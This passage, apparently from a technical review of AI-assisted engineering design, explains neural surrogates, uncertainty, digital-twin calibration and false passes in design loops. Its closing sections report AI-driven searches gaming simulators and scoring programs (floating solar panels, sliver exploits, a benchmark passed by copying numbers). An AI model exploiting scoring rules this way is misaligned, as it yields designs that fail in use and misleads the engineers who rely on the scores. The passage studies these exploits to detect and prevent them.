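3. The network receives a shape, usually as thousands of points on its surface, and outputs a value such as pressure at every point. At first these values are meaningless.
4. A program compares the output with the simulated result and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over all the training cases, many times.
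5. Training stops when the error on some of the reserved cases no longer falls. The engineers then measure the final error on other reserved cases, which played no part in training.

de Campos, Drygala and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability*, write the fourth step as a minimisation. If *x*ⱼ is a training design, *y*ⱼ its simulated result and *ŷ*(*x*ⱼ, *θ*) the network's prediction, training looks for the internal numbers *θ* that minimise

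(1/*n*) Σⱼ ‖*y*ⱼ − *ŷ*(*x*ⱼ, *θ*)‖²

which is the average squared error over the *n* training cases.

Published results usually give a relative error, which is the size of the error divided by the size of the true result. Suppose the true pressures at two points are 3 and 4, and the surrogate predicts 3.3 and 3.6. The errors are 0.3 and −0.4, with a combined size of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The true pressures have a combined size of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the relative error is 0.5/5 = 0.10. A surrogate that predicted zero everywhere would have a relative error of 1.

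*ArGEnT* (2026), which tests surrogates on jet-engine brackets, reports that stress is harder to predict than displacement and suggests that this is because stress changes much more sharply from point to point. This matters in design loops because strength limits usually apply to the peak stress.

### How a surrogate estimates its own error

A surrogate's uncertainty comes from having too few relevant training cases, or from a network that cannot reproduce every detail. It has little to do with randomness in the data, because a simulation run twice on the same input gives the same answer. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA compared three ways to estimate this uncertainty.

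A deep ensemble is the easiest method to follow. Engineers train several copies of the same network from different random starting points and use the disagreement between their predictions to estimate the uncertainty. If five copies predict peak stresses of 190, 195, 200, 205 and 210 megapascals, the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is about 8. The range within two standard deviations of the mean, 200 ± 16 megapascals, should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

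In practice that range is much too narrow, because copies trained on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes. In NVIDIA's test on car bodies, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true value only 68% of the time. Tangsali and colleagues used 100 solved cars not used in training to calculate a correction, which made the ranges roughly three times as wide. The same correction would turn 200 ± 16 into 200 ± 48. On further cars of the same body style, the corrected ranges contained the true value 95% of the time.

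Dropout needs only one network, which the software runs repeatedly (20 times in this test) with different parts randomly switched off to measure how much the answers vary. The uncorrected ranges contained the true value 51% of the time. A Gaussian process layer needs one network and one run. It compares a new input with reference points learned in training, and its uncertainty is meant to grow as the input becomes less like those points. It also learns the typical size of the remaining errors. Its uncorrected ranges did best, containing the true value 90% of the time, but nearly all of their width came from the learned error size rather than the comparison.

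All three methods assigned higher uncertainty to the parts of a car where the error was larger, so the estimates can show an engineer which parts to check. They were less useful for deciding which whole cars to simulate again, because sending the most uncertain cars back to the solver only modestly reduced the error among the rest.

### Familiar and unfamiliar shapes

The training loss measures the network's error only on the training cases. The network can usually interpolate well between similar cases, but training has not corrected its predictions for shapes unlike any of them.

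Nerrise and colleagues derive a bound that separates two causes. In words, it is:

change in average error ≤ *L* × (distance between the new shapes and the training shapes) + (difference in physics)

Here *L* measures how quickly the error can change as the shape changes. The last term covers differences in solver, mesh, speed or turbulence model. A surrogate can therefore fail on a shape nearly identical to one in its training data if the new simulation differs in any of these.

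In *CarBench*, Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of shape alone by keeping the solver and air speed constant. They used the DrivAerNet++ cars, which have three rear-end styles: fastbacks with a long sloping rear, notchbacks with a separate boot, and estatebacks with a long roof. When the training set included all three styles, a network called Transolver had a relative error of 0.150 on new cars. They then retrained the network without one or two of the styles and tested it on those left out.

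| Styles in training | Training designs | Unfamiliar style tested | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estateback, fastback | 5,374 | Notchback | 0.173 |
| Fastback, notchback | 5,388 | Estateback | 0.239 |
| Fastback | 4,265 | Estateback, notchback | 0.254 |
| Estateback | 1,108 | Fastback, notchback | 0.398 |
| Notchback | 1,122 | Estateback, fastback | 0.430 |
| Estateback, notchback | 2,231 | Fastback | 0.489 |

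The error rose every time, with increases ranging from slight to more than threefold. Part of the rise comes from smaller training sets, because the collection contains far more fastbacks than anything else, and the two effects can't be separated in this experiment. The most reassuring result was for notchbacks, where the error rose by only 0.02 with over 5,000 training designs and two related styles.

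Changing the simulation as well as the shape increases a surrogate's error far more. Nerrise and colleagues applied a Transolver trained on DrivAerML to four other collections, which differed in shape, solver, scale and air speed. Its error rose from 0.042 on DrivAerML to between 0.73 and 1.04, which is hardly better than predicting zero pressure everywhere.

Training on ten new simulations from each collection reduced the error to between 0.10 and 0.26. However, adapting a trained network beat training a new one on the same ten simulations in only 17 of 40 comparisons across five surrogates and four collections. Adapting a network also made it less accurate on the original cars, where Transolver's error rose from 0.042 to at least 0.27. Including some of the original simulations in the training kept that error below 0.10.

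Results for structural problems vary more. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates on one range of dimensions or process settings and tested them on another, using methods meant to help them adapt. For hot-rolled steel, the best surrogate's error rose from 0.02 in the familiar range to 0.20 in the unfamiliar one. For sheet-metal forming and electric-motor rotors, the best surrogates did about equally well in both. In *Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation*, Kunz and Choudhary (2026) report that, in the most favourable case, their surrogate explained over 97% of the variation in stress on a flat part with an unfamiliar hole and load. Because the loss of accuracy depends on the problem, a team has to measure it on its own parts.

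A model's average error can also fall while the error that matters most to engineers rises. In the sheet-forming test, the adaptation method reduced Transolver's average error in the unfamiliar range from 0.072 to 0.055, but its error in the stress along the centre line, the quantity engineers use, rose from about 0.03 to 0.13.

The surrogate's own uncertainty gives only partial warning of unfamiliar shapes. Tangsali and colleagues trained an ensemble only on fastbacks. On estatebacks, its pressure error rose by 35% but its uncertainty rose by only 11%. Even so, in a randomly chosen pair of one estateback and one fastback, the estateback had the higher uncertainty 88% of the time. For notchbacks the figure was 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but this did little harm because the error on notchbacks had risen by only 4%.

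Results were worse in a test on wing sections, where, after correction on familiar angles to the airflow, errors at steeper and shallower angles were typically two to nearly five times as large as the uncertainty implied. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (2026) reports a method whose uncertainty estimates stayed reliable even on the quarter of test shapes furthest from the training data. Those shapes came from the benchmarks' ordinary test sets, so the result may not hold for a new body style.

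A surrogate's reported accuracy depends on how its developers chose the test cases. *Architecture-Aware Mixed Precision for Replica-Exchange Training of Geometry-Aware Neural Operators* (2026) uses data on 2,105 jet-engine brackets, each under three loads, which gives 6,315 cases. It puts 80% of the cases in the training set and the rest in the test set, without keeping each bracket's three cases together. If the split is random, about 96% of the test cases involve a bracket that also appears in training under another load. The paper notes that this measures performance on new cases and loads, not new shapes. A design loop that generates new shapes needs a test on shapes that don't appear in training under any load.

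### What 10,000 designs cost

The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume a two-hour simulation, a surrogate that takes 0.1 seconds per design, 500 training cases and a final check of the best 50 designs.

| | Simulate everything | Surrogate, then recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Solve 500 training cases | – | 1,000 hours |
| Score 10,000 designs | 20,000 hours | About 17 minutes |
| Simulate the best 50 | – | 100 hours |
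| Total | 20,000 hours | About 1,100 hours |

On one computer, the simulation's 20,000 hours is two years and three months, and the surrogate's 1,100 hours is about six and a half weeks. With 100 computers, the times fall to just over eight days and about 11 hours. The surrogate scores a design 72,000 times faster than the simulation, but the whole job is only 18 times faster, because solving the training cases takes over 90% of the 1,100 hours. The table leaves out the time to train the network itself.

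The surrogate starts to save time only after about 550 designs. The stent search used 15 simulations, so generating 500 training cases would have taken 33 times as many simulations as the search itself. Surrogates make more sense when a company searches the same family of parts repeatedly, since each later search needs only the 17 minutes and the recheck. A new family may need new training cases.

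Quoted speeds also need checking, because they may cover only part of the surface. In CarBench, Transolver takes 0.03 seconds per car, but it predicts only 10,000 of the surface's roughly 455,000 points in that time. Interpolating the rest nearly doubled the error, from 0.144 to 0.271. Predicting every point directly gave an error of 0.148 and took between 1.2 and 1.9 seconds. The slower method would take up to about five hours for 10,000 cars, which is still short compared with the computing time for the training cases.

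### Screen, recheck, retrain

The usual compromise is to score thousands of designs with the surrogate and recheck the best few with the full simulation. Engineers then add the new results to the training set, retrain the surrogate and continue the search. De Campos and colleagues recommend conventional simulation of final designs in high-stakes work, partly because it also supplies training data on the kinds of designs that customers ask for.

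The recheck should happen during the search as well as at the end. An optimiser moves towards high scores, including scores that are high only because the surrogate is wrong there. In *Online Surrogate Repair*, Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026) tested this on 20 artificial problems, each with a single best design. A language-model agent searched for 200 rounds using a surrogate's scores. They measured regret, the gap between the true quality of the chosen design and that of the best one, as a fraction of the typical range.

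| Expensive checks | Average regret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.143 |
| 32, all before the search | 0.098 |
| 32, spread through the search | 0.055 |
| 200, one in every round | 0.028 |

Spreading the checks out worked better because the search showed which designs were worth checking. Using 32 checks gave about three quarters of the improvement over no checks that came from checking in every round. The test problems were tables of numbers, and the researchers' other test was on materials, so the exact savings may differ for mechanical parts.

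The choice of designs to recheck matters as much as the number. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues ran 32 checks where the surrogate was most uncertain, a natural way to improve its overall accuracy, and regret fell by 0.06. They then chose designs by expected improvement, which favours those with a good chance of beating the best confirmed result by a wide margin. Regret fell by 0.41, although the surrogate's average accuracy improved less. The surrogate in a design loop must be accurate for the leading designs, but large errors on poor ones are acceptable.

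A reduced model can screen designs instead, and it needs no training set. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) finds that when a low-fidelity model and a high-fidelity one rank the same designs highest, running the high-fidelity model on the low-fidelity model's top designs works about as well as more elaborate methods. When the top rankings differ, this approach fails and a learned correction helps a great deal. The overall correlation between the models is a poor guide to which case applies, because they can rank thousands of bad designs similarly and still differ on which ten are best. Before relying on a reduced model, a team could run both models on about twenty designs, including several top candidates, and compare the rankings.

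*A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a correction that uses many fast runs to establish the general trend and a few slower, more accurate runs to find where it is biased. Suppose the reduced model underestimates strain by 20% in thin struts and 5% in thick ones. After a few designs have been run through both models, a statistical model can estimate these errors and correct the fast score of every later design according to its strut width. *Robust Active Learning for More Efficient and Reliable Paths to Optimal Design* (2026) makes the choice of model part of the search. Each new design gets both runs unless it passes a screening criterion, in which case it gets only the fast one. The software reassesses the choice of model after every result.

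### Designing with and without finite-element feedback

A language model can also judge a part from pictures, which takes less computation than any simulation. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026) tested how much is lost by relying on pictures instead of simulation. The team included researchers from TU Dresden and MAN Truck & Bus.

Twenty load cases, such as an arched bridge, each specified the supports, the forces and the space the part may occupy. Combining each case with five sizes and five force levels gave 500 problems. One AI agent planned the part, another wrote the CAD program, a third reviewed the geometry and a fourth ran a finite-element simulation and reported the result. The agents had up to ten attempts to design a part that used little material and had a safety factor between 2 and 5. The safety factor is the material's yield strength divided by the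 highest stress. A part counted as too weak below 2 and overbuilt above 5.

To test the effect of simulation feedback, Berger and colleagues switched off the reviewers' physics-based tools and left the reviewers only images of the part. With the feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59%) reached the target range, compared with 6 of 27 (22%) without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008), but with only 27 designs, the true rate without feedback could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%.

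Most of the designs that missed the target without simulation feedback were too strong. Depending on the language model, 50% to 80% of the designs made from images alone were too strong, compared with 18% to 33% of those made with simulation. The share of designs that were too weak changed less consistently. The feedback therefore mainly helped the agents remove surplus material, and the study is much weaker evidence that it prevents dangerous parts.

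One iteration cost between $0.02 and $0.20 in model calls, depending on the model, and took 29 seconds on average. The agents needed between 2.5 and 6 iterations on average to reach a valid design, so each valid design cost roughly $0.08 to $1.20 and took one to three minutes. Topology optimisation took 19 seconds for a complete run on the same problems. The paper compares that complete run with a single iteration by the agents, which understates the optimiser's speed advantage. Unlike the optimiser, the agents produce an editable CAD model.

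A design could reach the right safety factor and still be unacceptable. In the main experiment, between 9% and 86% of the designs, depending on the language model, extended outside the permitted space. All the parts were made of the same aluminium alloy and carried steady loads, with no vibration, heat or fatigue. Stronger models have since replaced the four tested, which were from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

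Simulation feedback also helps less when a part has many requirements. On the engineering briefs that Son and colleagues collected, only one of 400 revised attempts met every requirement after one round of finite-element feedback, although longer loops did better.

The most serious limit of the Dresden study is that the same solver guided the agents and judged their designs. If the mesh was too coarse to capture a stress peak in a sharp corner, both the agents and the final assessment missed it. The figure of 49 out of 83 therefore measures how well the agents' designs performed in that solver. Starostina and colleagues avoided this problem for one stent design by checking it in a separate, fuller model that the agent had never used. The Dresden parts would be much easier to check, because a whole iteration, including simulation, takes about half a minute. Even if a finer mesh in a different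 solver took ten minutes per part, checking all 110 designs would take less than a day.

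## Correcting the models with a digital twin

A finer mesh or a second solver can reveal numerical errors but not wrong inputs. If two solvers use the same mistaken stiffness for a bolted joint, their results will agree but be wrong. Measurements can correct such inputs, and a digital twin makes these corrections routine because it tracks one particular object through measurements. *Digital Twins Need Feedback* (2026) points out that a twin can also help engineers choose what to measure next.

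### How a measurement changes a model

Updating works best when it adjusts parameters that are uncertain and strongly affect something a sensor can measure. *A Paradigm Shift to Assembly-like Finite Element Model Updating* (2025) tests an updating method on an experimental aircraft wing with a skin of 47 printed pieces. For one of the wing's plastics, it lists a stiffness of 2.6 to 3.0 gigapascals and a density of 1170 to 1180 kilograms per cubic metre. The stiffness could be wrong by several per cent and the density by less than one per cent, so adjusting the density would achieve little.

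The model then predicts what the sensor should read, and engineers or software compare the prediction with the actual reading. Suppose engineers believe that a joint has a stiffness of 200 kilonewtons per millimetre, with a standard deviation of 10. At that stiffness, the model predicts a natural frequency of 150 Hz, but a vibration sensor measures 145.4 Hz. If the joint alone determines the frequency, stiffness is proportional to frequency squared, so the measured frequency implies a stiffness of 200 × (145.4/150)², or about 188 kilonewtons per millimetre. An error of about 1.9 Hz in the frequency gives this stiffness estimate a standard deviation of 5.

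The last step is to revise the parameter. Both figures contain some information, so the new estimate is an average weighted by one over the square of each standard deviation. The weights are 1/10² = 0.01 for the prior belief and 1/5² = 0.04 for the measurement:

estimate = (0.01 × 200 + 0.04 × 188) / (0.01 + 0.04) = 190.4

standard deviation = 1/√(0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 4.5

The measurement gets 80% of the weight because its standard deviation is half as large. The formula assumes that the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

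It also gives the same standard deviation however much the two figures disagree. A measurement of 150 would have produced an estimate of 160 ± 4.5, which fits neither figure. Engineers should therefore check the gap between the figures before accepting an update. A gap of 12 is unremarkable, because the expected scatter is √(10² + 5²), or about 11. A gap of 50 would be more than four times the expected scatter and would suggest a fault in the sensor, the model or the original belief.

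Real digital twins have many parameters, and finding out how each one affects the readings usually requires running the model. Calibration is then a search much like the design search, and it can need as many simulations.

### From the old object to the next design

The corrected values, such as loads, enter the next design's simulation as inputs. *Certification Ready Designs Digital Twin* (2025) describes how a physics-based twin can use a few embedded sensors to infer stresses where there are no sensors, and the unknown loads that caused them. Suppose sensors on several EXCITE flights recorded at most 8 g when the parachute opened, instead of the 10 g in the requirements. The force on the bracket would be 106 newtons rather than 132, and a design loop using the lower load could remove more metal. Engineers should be slow to allow this, because a few flights probably don't include the hardest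 opening the bracket will face. But if a measured load is above the requirement, they should use it in the next design immediately.

Measurements can also replace published material data. *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins for desiccant-based low-dew-point air-conditioning systems* (2026) calibrates a model of equipment that dries air with a moisture-absorbing wheel. In the calibrated model, the wheel holds much less moisture at 130 °C than published data for the material predict. An engineer who designed the next wheel from the published data would underestimate how completely heating dries it. The EXCITE tests pointed to a similar problem with the data sheets for printed alloys. Strength tests on samples from the machine that will print the next bracket would give the design loop more accurate material data.

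Engineers can compensate for manufacturing deviations by adjusting the digital model. In *Quantifying water-driven geometric uncertainties in powder bed concrete printing* (2026), researchers scanned printed concrete prisms that had come out too large. They removed one layer of 5.7 mm blocks from the digital model in each direction (from 28 × 7 × 7 blocks to 27 × 6 × 6) and printed it again. The new prism was closer to the intended shape and had a much smaller maximum deviation, although this was a preliminary trial on one simple shape. *GraphCompNet* (2025) automates this correction for 3D-printed parts, using one network to predict the deviations and another to alter the design to compensate for them.

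Any of these corrections can make a surrogate out of date. A surrogate trained with a joint stiffness of 200 still reflects that value after the stiffness in the twin changes to 190.4. Solving all the training cases again would take as long as the first time. Engineers can avoid repeating them by making the uncertain parameters inputs to the surrogate from the start, though it will then need more training cases.

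### A turbine blade redesigned after dust damage

Jet engines are the best-documented recent case of field data improving a later product. Fine desert dust wears down the hottest parts of an engine, so airlines have to remove the engine for maintenance sooner. GE Aerospace first addressed this on the GEnx, an engine for the Boeing 787. Engineers moved some of the cooling holes in the turbine blades by no more than the width of a few hairs and developed a more resistant coating for the combustor. *GE Aerospace Is Committed to Raising the Bar on Engine Durability* (Noon, 2025) reports that the upgrades more than doubled the time the engine stays on the wing in harsh conditions.

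CFM International, a joint company of GE Aerospace and Safran, applied those lessons to its LEAP engine. Engineers ran several engines through thousands of simulated flights, some with dust, some without and some with improved parts. These tests reproduced the blade wear that airlines were seeing, according to GE Aerospace's article *FAA Certifies More Durable Hardware for CFM LEAP-1A Engine* (Stowe, 2024). Engineers then changed the blade's casting, cooling, tip and trailing edge, along with two neighbouring parts.

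The US regulator certified the new parts for the LEAP-1A in December 2024. By July 2026, 40% of the LEAP-1A fleet was flying with them, according to CFM International's *CFM Secures Certification for LEAP-1B Durability Upgrades* (2026), and US and European regulators had certified a similar kit for the LEAP-1B. CFM expects this kit to double time on wing in harsh conditions. The doubling is a design target for both LEAP models but a reported result for the GEnx.

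The evidence comes from the manufacturers, who changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the cooling holes contributed. Noon credits modelling, testing and field experience without describing a digital twin. The case also shows how slow the physical half of a design loop can be. The regulator certified the improved parts more than eight years after the LEAP-1A entered service in August 2016.

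There is little published evidence that a digital twin in the strict sense has led to a better product. The closest example is an off-road tracked vehicle. In *Validation of Product Requirements*, Manvi, Suber and colleagues (2025) compared driving data with the vehicle's specifications and marked the unmet ones for later design cycles. They also used the calibrated twin to simulate climbing steps too high to test in the field. The simulated vehicle met its requirements, but there are no measurements at those heights to confirm the result. A follow-up by Suber, Bradley and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Track Vehicle Design Engineering Through Digital Twins*, reports preliminary performance gains from small design changes, but these remain predictions until someone builds and drives the modified vehicle.

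Other fields show the same gap. *From proof of concept to practice* (An and Jiang, 2026) examined 100 highly cited studies of optical surfaces, most of them designed with AI. Half included measurements, but only 15% used them to improve the design. *A data-driven approach to linking design features with manufacturing process data* (2025) reports that factories use machine data mostly to detect faults and rarely to improve designs systematically. For printed fuel cells, *Additive Manufacturing as a Design Enabler for Air-Breathing Electrochemical Devices* proposes the full loop as a future milestone, in which sensor data would update a reduced model and trigger a change of shape, and tests on the next printed cell would confirm the gain.

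### The next joint is a different joint

The estimate of 190.4 ± 4.5 applies only to the joint that engineers measured, and a candidate design will have a new joint. To predict the stiffness of a new joint made in the same way, engineers have to split the original standard deviation of 10 into uncertainty about the average stiffness of such joints and variation between individual joints. Suppose these have standard deviations of 6 and 8, which together give √(6² + 8²) = 10.

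| Estimate | Stiffness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Any joint, before measurement | 200 | 10 |
| The measured joint | 190.4 | 4.5 |
| A new joint, after measuring one | 196.5 | 9.5 |
| A new joint, after measuring ten that average 188 | 190.4 | 8.4 |

One measurement greatly reduces the uncertainty about the measured joint but only slightly reduces it for the next one. Even with a thousand measurements, the standard deviation for a new joint could not fall below 8. A loop that used 4.5 instead would leave too little margin in the new design.

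This mistake shows up when prototypes differ from predictions by more than the twin's stated uncertainty. Engineers can prevent it by measuring several units and feeding both the average and the variation between units into the design loop. They also need to check whether the new design will operate under conditions the twin has not covered. In the air-conditioning study, even the manufacturer's rated operating point was outside the range in which the researchers' facility operated.

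### A good fit for the wrong reason

Calibration can also adjust the wrong parameter. Suppose the joint sits on a frame that flexes too. The joint's true stiffness is 200 and the frame's is 500, but the model has 600 for the frame. Together the real parts have a stiffness of 1/(1/200 + 1/500), or about 143. If the software can adjust only the joint, it will lower the joint's stiffness to 187.5, and the model will match the measurement exactly. If the next design replaces the joint with a weld so stiff that only the frame flexes, the model will predict a stiffness of 600, but the real structure will have 500.

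Warning signs include a fitted value that is implausible or that changes with the operating conditions. For example, in *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of anal cancer with ten parameters, each the yearly chance that a precancerous lesion heals in one age group. The model closely matched the observed cancer rates, but the fitted chances swung up and down between neighbouring age groups, which makes no clinical sense. The swings disappeared when the researchers required that the chance never rise with age.

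Engineers can add similar physical limits, or take a measurement that separates the parameters. For the joint and frame, a gauge that measures movement across the joint alone would be enough. In the air-conditioning study, one parameter had little effect in ordinary conditions, so the researchers set its value using very dry air, where its effect was about ten times larger.

Measurements left out of calibration provide a further check if they cover different conditions, because readings from the same flight could reproduce the same mistake. *Developing a Calibrated Physics-Based Digital Twin for Construction Vehicles* (2025) calibrates the simulated ground under a vehicle with a bucket, then, without changing the calibrated values, compares the simulation with a test in a different configuration.

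### Drifting sensors

When a sensor drifts, more readings pull the estimate further from the true value and shrink its stated uncertainty. Suppose the joint's true stiffness is 194, but a drifting sensor makes it appear to be 188. After one reading, the estimate is 190.4 ± 4.5, which is still consistent with the true value. If the software treats 100 such readings as independent, the estimate becomes 188.0 ± 0.5, which is 12 standard deviations from the true value.

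Sensor drift typically appears as a steadily growing gap between one sensor and the model while the other sensors still agree with the model. A loosening joint should instead change several readings in the pattern the model predicts. Regular checks against a reference, or a second sensor of a different type, help distinguish the two. The update should also allow for a constant error that repeated readings cannot remove. If all of the sensor's uncertainty of 5 could be such an error, 100 readings give no more information than one, and the standard deviation should stay at 4.5.

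### When the model changes after the review

When the twin updates the model automatically, an unchanged design that passed review can start to fail. Suppose reviewers accept a bracket with a predicted frequency of 102 Hz, against a minimum of 100 Hz, when the model's joint stiffness is 200. The twin then lowers the stiffness to 190.4. If the joint governs the frequency, the prediction falls to 99.5 Hz and the bracket fails. An update can also make a rejected design pass. If the update arrives during a search, the loop will compare scores from two versions of the model.

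If the digital twin updates the model during a search or review, an unchanged design may score differently when rerun, or a reviewed result may become impossible to reproduce. Engineers can prevent this by freezing the model for each search and review, and recording its version, parameter values and calibration data with every result. The live twin can keep updating a separate copy. Before adopting the new values, engineers rerun the accepted designs. A new review should follow if any design now breaks a limit, or if its margin has shrunk by more than an amount agreed in advance.

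Medical researchers have proposed similar rules for twins of patients. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) calls for validation on independent data, decision rules set beforehand, human review, version control and an audit trail. If the use of the twin changes, the process starts again from defining the decision and its risks. An engineering team would have to do the same if it used a twin built for scheduling maintenance to justify thinner metal.

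### AI agents that set a twin's parameters

Ordinary calibration can tune a model's parameters, but it can't detect that a fan has been replaced. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) makes this point about buildings and describes early AI agents that recalibrate models and sensors using control-system data and design documents. An agent that reads the maintenance log might avoid attributing the effects of a new fan to a change in the insulation.

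The best measurements of how well agents calibrate models come from the cancer model. Gómez-Guillén and colleagues gave a language model agent the meaning of each parameter, a summary of the simulation code and, after every run, the mismatch in each age group. The agent proposed new values with a written reason, and separate software checked them against the limits and ran the simulation. The agent had 16 simulations, compared with 110 for a Bayesian optimisation method. Over ten repeats without the clinical rule, the agent's median error was about 27 times lower than the Bayesian method's. With the rule, the two methods did about equally well.

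If a simulation takes two hours, 16 runs would take 32 hours and 110 would take more than nine days. The saving may be smaller in practice, because the researchers fixed both budgets in advance and the Bayesian method might have done well with fewer runs. On the fast cancer model, the agent was four to seven times slower overall because it spent most of its time running the language model, a fairly small one (Qwen3.6 27B) on a workstation.

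The errors in this comparison measure fit to the calibration data, which is a weak test of whether the parameters are right. The fits without the clinical rule were very close but made no medical sense. The agent also relied on general medical knowledge from its training, which may have covered much less about a company's own alloy or joint. A team that uses a hosted language model should also record the model's version, because a change of model can change the calibration.

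Evidence from engineering is weaker. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), language model agents adjusted the order of ingredients and the mixing intensity in a simulated container. The evaluation was qualitative and showed only that the agents could operate the simulation. Xia warns that if the simulation leaves out or distorts part of the physics, agents can choose values that look plausible but are physically invalid, so their choices need real-world tests.

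The thesis does give numbers for agents that run equipment through a twin. In one study, 88% of production plans were executable. In another, GPT-4o, now an old model, chose the correct command in 81% of 100 test cases, and training on examples raised the larger models' accuracy to between 95% and 100%. Current models would probably score above 81% without that training, but choosing the correct command doesn't show that the twin's stiffness or friction values are accurate.

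A more informative test would use a simulated structure with known parameters. Researchers could add a drifting sensor or an unrecorded repair, then count how often the agent finds the real cause instead of adjusting whichever parameter improves the fit.

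## Finding designs that pass in simulation but are wrong

Measurements can make a model more accurate on average, but a loop keeps the design with the best score, and sometimes that score is good because of an error. The result is a false pass, a design that meets every limit in the loop but would fail in use. False passes have four causes, and a check that exposes one can easily miss the others.

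| Cause | What is wrong | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator exploit | The design benefits from an error or gap in the simulation or scoring rule | Solar panels hanging in mid-air | A different solver, a physical limit, a look at the shape |
| Selection bias | The winning score contains a lucky error | A safety factor of 2.23 that scores 2.46 | A new assessment with independent errors |
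| Unwritten requirement | The list of limits is incomplete | A stent that needs more force to crimp | People who make, fit or use the part |
| Wrong set-up | The solver correctly solves a different problem | A load in the wrong units | A hand calculation from the original brief |

### Solar panels with nothing holding them up

A flat solar panel collects little when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. in Boston at midsummer, it catches about a third of the light it would if it faced the sun. A 2012 study proposed three-dimensional structures that face the sun for more of the day. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, used Google's AI tools to look for better ones. A language model wrote short programs that each generated a structure from triangular panels. A simulator calculated the energy each structure would collect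 on 21 June, and the search kept modifying the programs that scored well. The simulator traced rays from points on each panel towards the sun, at six-minute intervals through the daylight hours, and checked whether another panel blocked them.

The first search produced designs about four times as efficient as the flat panel. Some included floating panels with no connection to the ground, and light passed under them to reach the other panels. The simulator calculated only light, and no rule required the structure to stand up.

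Google's coding agent identified the problem and proposed a connectivity check. The check first marks the triangles that touch the ground, then repeatedly marks any triangle that shares a corner with a marked one until it can add no more. If any triangles remain unmarked, part of the structure is floating and the design receives a heavy penalty. This removes floating panels but doesn't test strength, so a large panel hanging from a single corner would still pass.

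The next search produced high-scoring designs with slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked almost on top of one another. The ray tracer missed gaps and features this small, so it let light pass through solid panels without casting a shadow and counted the same light for several panels. The search also tried placing panels outside the permitted box, where they would avoid shade. The researchers added penalties for overlapping panels and enforced the limits of the box.

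After these corrections, the designs collected between 1.8 and 2.3 times as much energy as the flat panel. An open cube that people had designed for the 2012 study collected 2.24 times as much. The best new design had the same panel area as the cube and collected 2.9% more energy, whereas the designs with floating panels had appeared to give an improvement of almost 80%.

A rough energy balance would have exposed the false score without anyone looking at the shape. Panels inside a box can't collect more direct sunlight than enters the box. By the study's formula for sunlight, a cube-shaped box in Boston on that day takes in about 2.2 times the light that falls on its base. The flat panel reflects roughly a sixth of its light, so even a structure that absorbed everything could score only about 2.6 times as much as the flat panel, which rules out the score of four.

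### Why patching can't show that no exploits remain

In each round, Brenner and colleagues ran the search, examined the best designs, and patched the simulator or the scoring rule before searching again. Each patch removes a kind of exploit that someone has recognised. If the next round looks clean, there may be no exploits left, or the remaining ones may look like good engineering. A floating panel is obviously wrong, but a picture of the structure won't show a ray-tracing error worth 3%, which could account for the best design's whole advantage over the open cube.

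Inspecting more designs gives only limited evidence that exploits are rare. Suppose engineers examine 60 randomly chosen high-scoring designs and find no exploits. If 5% of such designs contained one, this result would still have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰), so the inspection rules out only rates above about 5%. Engineers also find only the exploits they can recognise, and a longer search may reach quite different designs. Checks that don't depend on recognising the exploit, such as tracing the best structure again with a different ray tracer, give better evidence.

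Exploits also occur in machine learning systems other than language models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from several branches of machine learning, including 16 new first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. In many of the 26 cases, a system satisfied its objective as written without doing what the researchers wanted. The collection can't show how often this happens, because the cases were chosen for being surprising.

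### Attacking the scoring program before the search

Some exploits are easy to find in advance. In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) built a test environment in which AI agents design instruments that deliver neutron beams to a sample. Ding and Do tried to get good scores without designing anything, and documented nine faults in their own scoring and tasks, six of which are in the table.

| What happened | Cause | Remedy |
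|---|---|---|
| Opening the pinholes fully scored 11,992 times the target | Stray beam leaked around a shield and counted as signal | Check the geometry for a direct path |
| An optimiser chose a width of 2.1 m | It ignored the permitted range | Reject results outside the range |
| One fixed design passed about half the tasks | The tasks were too similar | Give each task its own specification |
| Copying two numbers from the brief passed 96.3% of tasks | The brief almost gave away the answer | Test simple copying rules first |
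| Correct instruments failed | The scoring program read the wrong detector | Match detectors by role and position |
| The best of 30 designs missed its own target when simulated again | Selection bias | Simulate every winner again |

The beam leak had also spoiled the reference answers. Of 35 stored "best" designs for that instrument, 22 were leaks.

Training raised a small language model's pass rate on a set of design tasks from 18.0% to 98.7%, but a simple rule that copied numbers from the brief, without any AI, did about as well. The increase had nearly led to a false claim of progress. Ding and Do rejected the tasks and wrote new ones whose targets came from hidden designs.

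On two kinds of task, the scoring program also rejects any result more than 10% above a physical limit. Passive optics can't concentrate a beam beyond a certain density, so the intensity at a detector can't exceed the source's brightness multiplied by the area, range of directions and range of wavelengths that the detector accepts. This check is reliable only when the simulation records enough neutrons. One legitimate design came out at 1.14 times the limit with 250 recorded neutrons, but at 0.99 times the limit with ten times as many simulated rays.

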